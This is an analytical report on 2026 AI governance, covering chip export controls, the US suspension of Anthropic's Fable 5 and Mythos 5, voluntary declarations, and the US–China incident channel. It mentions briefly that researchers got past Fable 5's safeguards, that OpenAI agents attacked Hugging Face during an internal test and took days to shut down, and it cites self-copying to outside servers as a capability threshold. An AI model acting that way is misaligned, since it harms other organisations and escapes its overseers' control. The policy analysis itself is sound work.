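| November 2026 | New controls cover data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies |

The Biden administration's diffusion rule was the closest the United States came to a worldwide system of export controls. It divided countries into three groups, with few limits for close allies, quotas for most others and a near-ban for China and Russia. It also put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the control list. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes how the Trump administration withdrew the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation", and promised a replacement.

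Approved Chinese customers can buy Nvidia's H200 chips under security conditions. The chips pass through the United States so the government can collect a 25% tariff (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

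Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October 2026. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be about 80,000 H200s, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 36 days. But on 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

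Smugglers also supply China with AI chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, some with false labels. On the same day, President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

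Enforcement has been uneven. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that BIS had not added a company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, even as it asked Congress for a 147% increase in enforcement funding.

It is hard to tell how much the controls have slowed China. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the controls failed, because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed as the restrictions grew, but the gap might have narrowed faster without them. They also point to OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different models, where Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. That growth reflects price and openness more than ability. In 2024 the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The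 controls have probably made Chinese progress slower and more expensive without stopping it.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify flaws in software.

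The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness.

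On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could access either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including its American customers.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

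Both uses were new. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. It is also odd to use a power aimed at particular countries' intelligence services to exclude civilians in countries such as Norway. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

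Kessler later told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one. He said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction. Four days later he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Sobhan (2026) lists the terms in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to restore the restrictions.

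Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the one attack demonstration that had worried officials (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). If those results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

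### Licensing without a licensing law

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary system in which developers could show their models to the government up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, nevertheless called the result a "de facto" licensing system.

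Conner had argued in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing, even though no single step did. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. OpenAI could in theory have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

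Conner's description is persuasive, because a company that releases a model only after officials agree is in much the same position as one that needs a licence. The difference is that an ordinary licensing law would provide published criteria and a way to appeal. Officials reportedly completed the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders do not know which models it covers.

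Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and inspectors from several countries could not do similar work for an international regime if Washington barred developers from sharing new models abroad.

### One state's power over a service the world uses

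The June order is the best evidence so far that a government can stop a frontier model quickly. Within a few hours, the United States withdrew a service available to hundreds of millions of people, which no UN body or treaty inspectorate could have done. The order worked because the models ran on servers Anthropic controlled and the company obeyed. It would not have stopped someone who had stolen a copy of the weights from running the model.

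Foreign users had no say in the order. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) observed that it cut allied governments off from a model important to their security. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, described decisions about access to frontier models as moving quietly out of open politics.

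Competitors took advantage of the shutdown. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2, promising access without borders. A Japanese laboratory advertised its model as free from the risk of export controls. An American order cannot cut off customers who switch to a downloaded model, but no government can recall that model if it proves dangerous. Export controls meant to reduce risk may therefore move users to systems that are harder to govern.

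The order also affected research. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad, and conclude that such a ban excludes most of the laboratories' engineers. This is probably an exaggeration, because export law does not count citizens or permanent residents as foreign persons. But the ban may still exclude some of the people best able to fix the problem.

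### What export controls leave out

Export controls can keep a dangerous system from foreigners, but they are a poor tool for a system that endangers everyone, including its builders. An American company that trains a dangerous model in Texas and lets only Americans use it exports nothing. OpenAI, for example, would not have needed an export licence to run the July test with American staff, even though its agents went on to attack another company.

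Renting chips was another way around the rules. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, which would cost around $140 million at $2 an hour. A Chinese company could buy that time from a data centre in Malaysia without importing any chips.

In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned operators. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American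 Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) uses "super intelligence" in the broad American sense, so the rule covers chips for ordinary AI work.

This approach is legally safer than the June order because it controls where chips go and what they are for, without classifying remote use as an export. It still relies on data centres knowing their customers. A Chinese developer could rent through several front companies, each too small to attract attention. Huawei reportedly used front companies to obtain more than two million chip components from TSMC, which had far fewer customers to check than a cloud provider does.

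Published software is the largest gap in export controls. American export rules generally do not apply to software that anyone can obtain, and the Wassenaar lists contain a similar exception. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the diffusion rule likewise controlled certain closed weights but excluded published ones. A company that needed a licence to send its weights to a customer in India could have avoided the requirement by publishing them.

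Congress could change the exception, but American courts have treated computer code as speech. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent rulings leave the government little room to regulate open-weight models. A new American law would also have little effect on Chinese developers. Moonshot, a Beijing company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that the model ranked first among open-weight models on an independent index a month later.

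Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Anyone with the weights can also try to train the missing skills back in.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most plausible chokepoint, since running many agents still takes a lot of computing power. A rule to stop someone from running a single copy on one server has to apply before the weights are published, and only the developer's own government, which for Kimi is China's,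 can easily enforce it.

### Can a tool of advantage become a shared rule?

Nuclear export controls offer an encouraging precedent. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The next year, the United States, the Soviet Union and five other suppliers met and agreed on common conditions for nuclear sales. Their group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, later required most buyers to accept international inspection of all their nuclear activities, and China joined in 2004. Rival countries had turned their separate controls into a shared rule that let a country buy reactors and fuel if it accepted inspectors.

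Nuclear suppliers could agree on export controls because they all wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other countries. American chip controls, by contrast, are mainly aimed at China, the country an AI agreement would most need to include. China could hardly regard them as a common safety rule while it was their main target and American developers faced no equivalent limit.

An AI version of the nuclear bargain would let any country buy advanced chips if it accepted limits on large training runs and inspections of how it used the chips. The United States would have to accept the same limits and inspections. Chip suppliers could refuse to sell to countries that stayed out, which would give governments a reason to join that declarations don't provide.

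This leverage is declining. An article in Just Security argues that export controls still impose costs and preserve leverage over critical chokepoints, but can no longer determine who leads in AI. Governments that want to trade chip access for safety commitments would therefore do better to try soon, before China can make enough good chips of its own.

Chinese behaviour gives mixed evidence on how much the offer is worth. After Washington approved H200 sales, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying the chips, even though they were better than the Chinese alternatives. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as a sign that China is not racing at any cost. It could equally mean that Beijing wants to escape American leverage before Washington uses it again. Chinese companies still bought $2.4 billion of licensed chips in one quarter, so many of them wanted more computing power.

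The strongest argument against using chips as leverage is that nobody can rely on the supplier. Washington stopped H20 sales and restored them three months later. It also withdrew Anthropic's models without warning and returned them within three weeks. A government that accepted inspections in exchange for chips would have to plan for the possibility that the same president or the next one might stop the shipments.

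An unreliable supplier may fail to get an agreement even if it offers excellent chips. Suppose a country gains 10 for each year in which it receives chips, but loses 30 at the start by revealing its data centres and slowing its own chip industry. If the supplier has a 20% chance of ending the deal after each year, the country can expect five years of chips, worth 50, and should accept. If the chance is 50%, it can expect only two years, worth 20, and should refuse.

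The United States could make its promise more credible by giving up the power to decide alone whether to cut off a participating country. A panel of supplier states, including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, could decide whether a buyer had broken the rules, and Congress could require the president to follow the panel's decision. Taiwan would also need a role, which China would resist. American officials could then use the foreign direct product rule only to enforce the panel's decisions, so they would give up much of the advantage that their controls were meant to protect.

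## The declarations and new bodies of 2026

Governments are a long way from sharing control of chip supplies, but they reached several smaller agreements on AI in 2026. The table lists the main ones and two bodies that began earlier.

| | Members | What members do | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission | Ask companies and other states to act | None |
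| US–China dialogue and incident channel, late September | Two countries | Discuss risks, warn each other of incidents | A direct channel |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Nine governments and nine companies | Promise common evaluation, disclosure and shutdown mechanisms | A planned public store of test results |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China and partner countries | Cooperate on developing, sharing and governing AI | A headquarters planned for Shanghai |
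| International measurement network | Government AI institutes, from nine countries and the EU at its start | Compare ways of testing models | Joint tests |

### The Call for Control

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), led by Norway and Finland, was the widest of the new statements. On 21 September, two days before the Security Council met on AI, its signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 signatory countries and listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among those that had not signed. Other leaders could still join.

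The signatories ask companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They ask UN member states to build on existing bodies and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

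The first request, for testing before deployment, would have come too late to stop OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because the attack happened during an internal test of models the company had not deployed. It is also odd to ask companies for mandatory testing, since only a government can make it mandatory. The signatories could require it in their own markets, but most of the leading developers are in countries whose leaders did not sign.

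The institution in the third request is the most ambitious part. Many proposals include standards and verification, but a duty to meet when a model reaches a certain level of ability is less common. It might work like this:

1. The institution sets a threshold, such as an agent's ability to copy itself to an outside server and keep running there without help.
2. A developer or a government evaluator finds that a model has this ability.
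3. The developer's government informs the institution.
4. The institution calls its members together within, say, 72 hours.
5. The members decide whether to ask for tighter security, limits on access or a pause in training.

States would choose the trigger in advance, while they could still discuss it calmly, so they would not spend weeks arguing over whether an event deserved a meeting. The Security Council's two-month delay after the July intrusion shows how much time this could save. The third step is the weak point because a government would have to report that its own developer had just gained a valuable ability. Without inspectors or whistleblowers, a rival might never learn of the ability.

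The Call also gives the institution no power to order a halt. The signatories ask states only to "explore" creating the institution, and set no date for a conference or a draft. They could propose a conference in the General Assembly, where they hold 20 of the 193 votes.

### The Paris Declaration

Seven weeks later, France brought governments and developers together to sign a text with more detailed promises. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Five of these governments had also signed the Call. The companies that signed were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

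The verbs in the declaration matter a great deal, because its developers commit to some things and only acknowledge or recognise others.

| Developers commit to | Developers only acknowledge or recognise |
|---|---|
| Disclosing their models' abilities, limits and known risks | The danger that people will remove a model's safeguards |
| Supporting independent evaluation, where appropriate and proportionate to the risk | The importance of monitoring new abilities in real time |
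| Installing ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use | The importance of rigorous internal attacks on their own models to find weaknesses |
| Working on a clear governance structure with independent oversight | The importance of reporting lines that protect their own researchers |

The shutdown promise fills the gap in the Call because it covers training and internal use. But the declaration sets no time limit. In July, OpenAI needed ten days after its decisive alert to find the last version still running, and a company that took as long to shut down a system could still claim to comply. The words "within their control" also exclude stolen copies and open-weight models that other people have downloaded.

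All the signatories agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a shared public store for them. This would let a health ministry in Sierra Leone see how an agent performed in a Japanese test. The section on incidents is much weaker. Under a heading that commits them to information sharing and early warning, the signatories recognise only the value of strengthening existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

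Governments themselves make only one firm promise, which is to give whistleblowers secure channels and protect them from retaliation. They recognise the need for laws on who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, but do not commit to passing them. The hospital in the earlier three-country example therefore still has no clear party to sue.

The declaration also commits its signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, but it does not specify which nation's authorities. An American company could take this to mean US authorities, and under the federal system, showing models to the government before release is officially voluntary.

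The United States, China, India, Germany, South Korea and the European Commission did not sign the Paris text, and neither did Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI or the leading Chinese developers. Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai were among the 16 companies that made voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The Paris text covers more of what happens inside a company than the Seoul commitments do, but far fewer of the main competitors accepted it.

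### The American and Chinese incident channel

The two countries missing from those lists, the United States and China, discussed a narrower arrangement. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the proposal concerned AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks.

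By the end of that week, President Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to establish the channel and a regular dialogue, but the two sides describe the arrangement differently. The White House, as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says both sides accepted the new term. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) refers to a dialogue on artificial intelligence and a channel for "AI-related incidents". The American term is broad and doesn't narrow what counts as an incident.

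Neither government has published criteria for sending an alert. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* that, as of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what a government should do after a warning. Bessent had said only that either side should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models.

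The two governments had promised another exchange in November. Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that the two sides expected to share methods for testing models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange.

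Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent added that the leaders wanted a human involved in every major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes, however, that neither side has explained how the new understanding will work.

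News reports of the summit describe talks between the leaders but no separate session of officials. The November exchange may therefore have been only part of the summit, with no testing method or incident threshold published as a result. The precedent is discouraging, since American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and the Biden administration left office without a second round.

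### The hotline of 1963

Some commentators compare the new channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which is often called the "red telephone" although it was a pair of teleprinters. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum to set up a direct link, which began working that August.

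The short memorandum specified a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio link through Tangier. Each side would send messages in its own language and supply equipment to the other. Operators then tested the line around the clock, so it was ready when the leaders first used it in a crisis, during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967.

The 1963 memorandum did not define an emergency either. The two countries did not agree until 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. The lack of a threshold in 2026 is therefore not fatal, as long as the channel works and the two sides agree on one in much less than the eight years it took then, which would be too long for AI.

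A more serious difference is that Washington and Moscow controlled their own missiles and could usually find out what had happened to them. Private companies run most American agents and may not know what their agents are doing. In July, OpenAI didn't link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 11 days after it began. If those agents had attacked a Chinese hospital, Washington would have had nothing to report in that time, even with a perfect line to Beijing.

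Silence could then be dangerous. Suppose Beijing thinks an unexplained intrusion from American servers has a 20% chance of being a deliberate attack. It expects Washington to send a warning after 90% of accidents, and a false warning in 30% of deliberate attacks to disguise them. If no warning came, Beijing would raise its estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack to about 64%.

| What Beijing receives | If the intrusion is deliberate | If it is an accident | Chance that it is deliberate |
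|---|---|---|---|
| A warning | 20% × 30% = 6% | 80% × 90% = 72% | 6 in 78, or 8% |
| Silence | 20% × 70% = 14% | 80% × 10% = 8% | 14 in 22, or 64% |

A warning from Washington reassures Beijing, but if none comes, Beijing's estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack more than triples. Suppose Washington actually learns of only 10% of accidents in time to give a warning. Silence should then barely change Beijing's estimate, which should be about 16%. But if Beijing still believes the figure is 90%, it will treat most American accidents as probable attacks. These numbers are invented, but the mistake is plausible, and it would be worse with a trusted channel than with none. Both governments can reduce the danger by requiring developers to report suspicious activity to them within hours, and by telling each other honestly how much they can detect.

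EconoTimes cites a similar concern from Christopher LaRoche, who argues that without shared criteria for warnings and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

A channel also works only if both sides are willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. The September summit may help a little, because it also produced a plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Monthly drills with simulated incidents would build the habit faster than annual meetings of ministers.

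### China's cooperation organisation

China is also building its own institution. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. A deputy foreign minister presented the idea to representatives of more than 30 countries, including Russia, South Africa, Qatar, South Korea and Germany, though attending did not commit them to join. The Chinese government suggested Shanghai for the headquarters.

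In 2025, China described three aims for its proposal: cooperation on innovation, help for developing countries that lag behind in AI, and coordination of national rules and standards. It paired the proposal with an action plan that also covered safety testing and risk assessment. The proposal did not include an international inspectorate or a limit on training. Of the institutions that Ho and colleagues describe, it is closest to the Frontier AI Collaborative, which would spread access to AI.

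By late September 2026 the organisation was apparently more than a proposal. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) quotes a reporter at a foreign ministry briefing who mentioned that China had recently founded it. That passing remark is weak evidence of how many states have accepted its founding terms or what its staff can do.

The same reporter suggested that the channel with Washington reflected the narrower American approach, and asked whether China was changing its position. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated China's support for the UN as the main channel and said it was also willing to talk with the United States. Xinhua's account of the reply does not mention the new organisation. China therefore appears to want several forums, and it may not have decided which should deal with dangerous models.

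The organisation could contribute most to governing superintelligent agents by bringing in countries that distrust Western institutions. It might train their regulators, give their hospitals tested models, and pass on warnings in an emergency. But an organisation that exists to spread AI has a reason to play down AI's dangers. It would also be poorly placed to inspect Chinese developers if it depended on Beijing for its money and models. Giving members other than China control of the safety budget would help, as would a separate safety staff with the right to publish its findings.

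### The measurement network

Regulators can't apply a threshold consistently if two laboratories get different results for the same model. Governments began working on this problem in 2024, when their AI institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Paris signatories want the network to make test results easier to compare and more accessible across regions.

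Two institutes can disagree by chance alone. Suppose that states must meet when an agent solves more than 65% of a set of hacking tasks. Two institutes each try 100 similar tasks, and the first records 60 successes while the second records 70. Only the second would call a meeting. Even if the agent's true success rate is 65% in both laboratories, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in seven. With 1,000 tasks each, chance would almost never produce a ten-point gap, so the institutes would know that they were testing differently and could look for the cause.

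The network's joint tests help find such causes. In 2024 and 2025 its members ran the same exercises on the same models, first with questions and later with agents. Differences in tools, instructions or translation can change a score, and engineers can fix these without a diplomatic agreement. This is probably why the network continued after a change of American government and a change of name.

The measurement network has no right to demand access to a model. Its members test only what developers or their own governments let them test. China was not among the founders, but a shared test for agents would be most valuable if Chinese and American evaluators both ran it. The network could offer Chinese institutes a joint exercise on an open-weight model, which would reveal no secrets.

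### Britain's plans for the G20

Britain did not sign the Call. Instead, Stanciuc reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China and India, so its negotiations would include from the start the states missing from the Call and the Paris Declaration.

The G20 has no founding treaty or permanent staff. Its chair sets the agenda, but decisions require consensus. Stan notes that the United States, which chairs the group in 2026, has asked it not to govern AI. A G20 summit in 2027 is therefore very unlikely to produce a binding limit on AI training.

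Financial regulation offers a more modest model. At their London summit in April 2009, G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. The board coordinates standards without a treaty, and its members put them into their own law and review one another's progress. A similar body for AI would not need the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, as a treaty would. Its members could agree on what counts as a serious incident, how quickly a company must report it, and how to test a shutdown mechanism.

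The leaders of 2009 were responding to a financial crisis that had already hurt nearly all of their countries, while the July intrusion hurt one company. Unless American views change, Britain may get only a working group and a sentence about human control. The group would still be useful if it wrote the missing definition of an incident.

### One body or many

In 2020 Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp asked whether the world should have a single AI organisation or several smaller ones. Their paper, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drew lessons from trade, environmental and arms control regimes. They found advantages to both approaches, and the agreements of 2026 are a first test of their reasoning.

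One argument for a single body is that it would have more political power. An organisation with broad authority can settle conflicts between rules and is harder for governments to ignore. Cihon and colleagues contrast the trade regime with environmental treaties, which are administered by many small secretariats. None of the arrangements of 2026 can impose a penalty, so the critics of fragmentation look right on this point. But merging them would not solve the problem, because American officials object more to a standing authority than to the number of bodies.

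Some members of the smaller groups do have the power to put pressure on others. The Netherlands and Japan both signed the Paris Declaration, and chipmakers everywhere depend on Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals. Neither government tied these exports to the declaration's promises. A single organisation might make it easier to do so, but the two countries could also do it themselves.

Small groups tend to reach agreement faster. In 1947, 23 countries finished their first round of tariff talks within seven months, while the 123 participants in the Uruguay Round of trade talks needed more than seven years. Size matters a lot when every member must agree. If each government independently had a 95% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all would accept it would be 90% for two governments, 63% for nine and 34% for the 21 members of the G20. Real governments influence one another, and a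 central body can use majority votes, so the decline need not be this steep.

The record of 2026 fits the argument about speed. The United States and China went from a proposal to an agreement on the channel in less than a week, but did so by leaving out the threshold, the staff and the response. Those parts take time, and even a small group can be slow to agree on them.

Cihon and colleagues also worry that centralised institutions are brittle. If a few states design a body badly, it may still last for decades because its members find it hard to change the treaty, so they consider a poor central structure potentially worse than fragmentation. This risk is greater for AI, where an organisation founded in 2023 might have concentrated on chatbots and public releases and then had no mandate over agents that attack during an internal test.

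Forum shopping means choosing the institution most likely to give the answer one wants. It can weaken rules, but it can also let reformers bypass a blocked institution. In the 1980s, for instance, rich countries moved intellectual property talks into the trade system because they expected stronger enforcement there. Developing countries then had to accept rules that many of them had resisted elsewhere.

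States were choosing their forums in 2026. France used the Security Council and a summit in Paris, Britain preferred the G20, and the United States dealt with China directly. Washington also signed an AI supply-chain agreement with nine countries. Asked about the agreement on 16 November, China's foreign ministry repeated the country's objection to exclusive circles (China News Service, 2026). Choosing between forums has done little harm so far, because none has strict rules for a state to escape. It would become dangerous if one organisation offered chips and models only after inspections and another offered them without inspections.

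A single organisation would make it easier for countries such as Kenya or Sierra Leone to take part, because a small foreign ministry cannot send experts to every meeting. But strict rules in that organisation would keep some states from joining. The usual compromise is a body with broad membership and weak rules. Twenty-four countries signed the Paris Declaration or had signed the Call by 21 September, but only five signed both. It is hard to tell whether the other 19 objected to the text they did not sign or just missed the meeting.

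The need to share incident warnings is the strongest argument for a single body. Connecting every pair of the 32 countries with specialised AI data centres would take 496 direct channels (32 × 31 ÷ 2), while connecting each country to a shared centre would take 32. The centre could also link small incidents in several countries to the same agent. The United States and China could keep their private line for secrets and still send basic facts to the centre.

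Limits on frontier training need few participants at first, and a large membership could easily dilute them. If one organisation handled everything, agreement on limits would have to wait for its slowest member. For now, it would be better to have a single incident centre and smaller groups that negotiate limits, provided that all of them use the same definitions and tests. Cihon and colleagues expected fragmentation to last for some time and wanted researchers to watch whether the separate bodies organised themselves. The Paris signatories' use of the measurement network is a modest sign that separate bodies can do so.

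### Whether small agreements grow into binding ones

Nuclear history gives some reason to hope that modest early agreements can lead to stronger ones. In 1985 the IAEA published voluntary guidelines on which nuclear accidents states should report and what information they should share. After the Chernobyl disaster the next year, negotiators built on that text, which helped them finish a binding convention in five months. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the partial test ban less than two months after the hotline memorandum, and their 1971 agreement set the threshold for using the line.

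AI declarations have not followed this path yet. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement in February 2025. Neither the United States nor China signed the Call or the Paris Declaration of 2026. The texts became more specific as the most important signatories stopped signing, and three years of summits produced no binding limit on frontier models.

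Voluntary promises can also take the place of law. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry adopted a safety programme called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members had reduced their pollution no faster than other chemical companies, and perhaps more slowly. At the time, the programme had no outside audits or real penalties. The Paris Declaration improves on this by providing for independent evaluation, but only where "appropriate".

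Governments also disagree about what the small agreements are for. The signatories of the Call want them to lead to an institution. American officials present the dialogue with China as an alternative to an institution, and could cite it as evidence that nothing more is needed. That argument will become more persuasive if the channel works well in a few minor incidents, even though a warning system cannot limit what anyone trains.

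The nuclear guidelines were useful in 1986 because they were precise enough for lawyers to turn into duties. The shutdown promise in the Paris Declaration could become a duty if it had a time limit and an annual test. The passage on incidents is too vague for that because it has no definition of an incident, no deadline for reports and no recipient for them. Governments could add all three in 2027 without American consent, and British, French and Japanese regulators could apply them to any company that sells AI in their markets. Negotiators would then have a tested text ready if a worse accident changed minds in Washington and Beijing.
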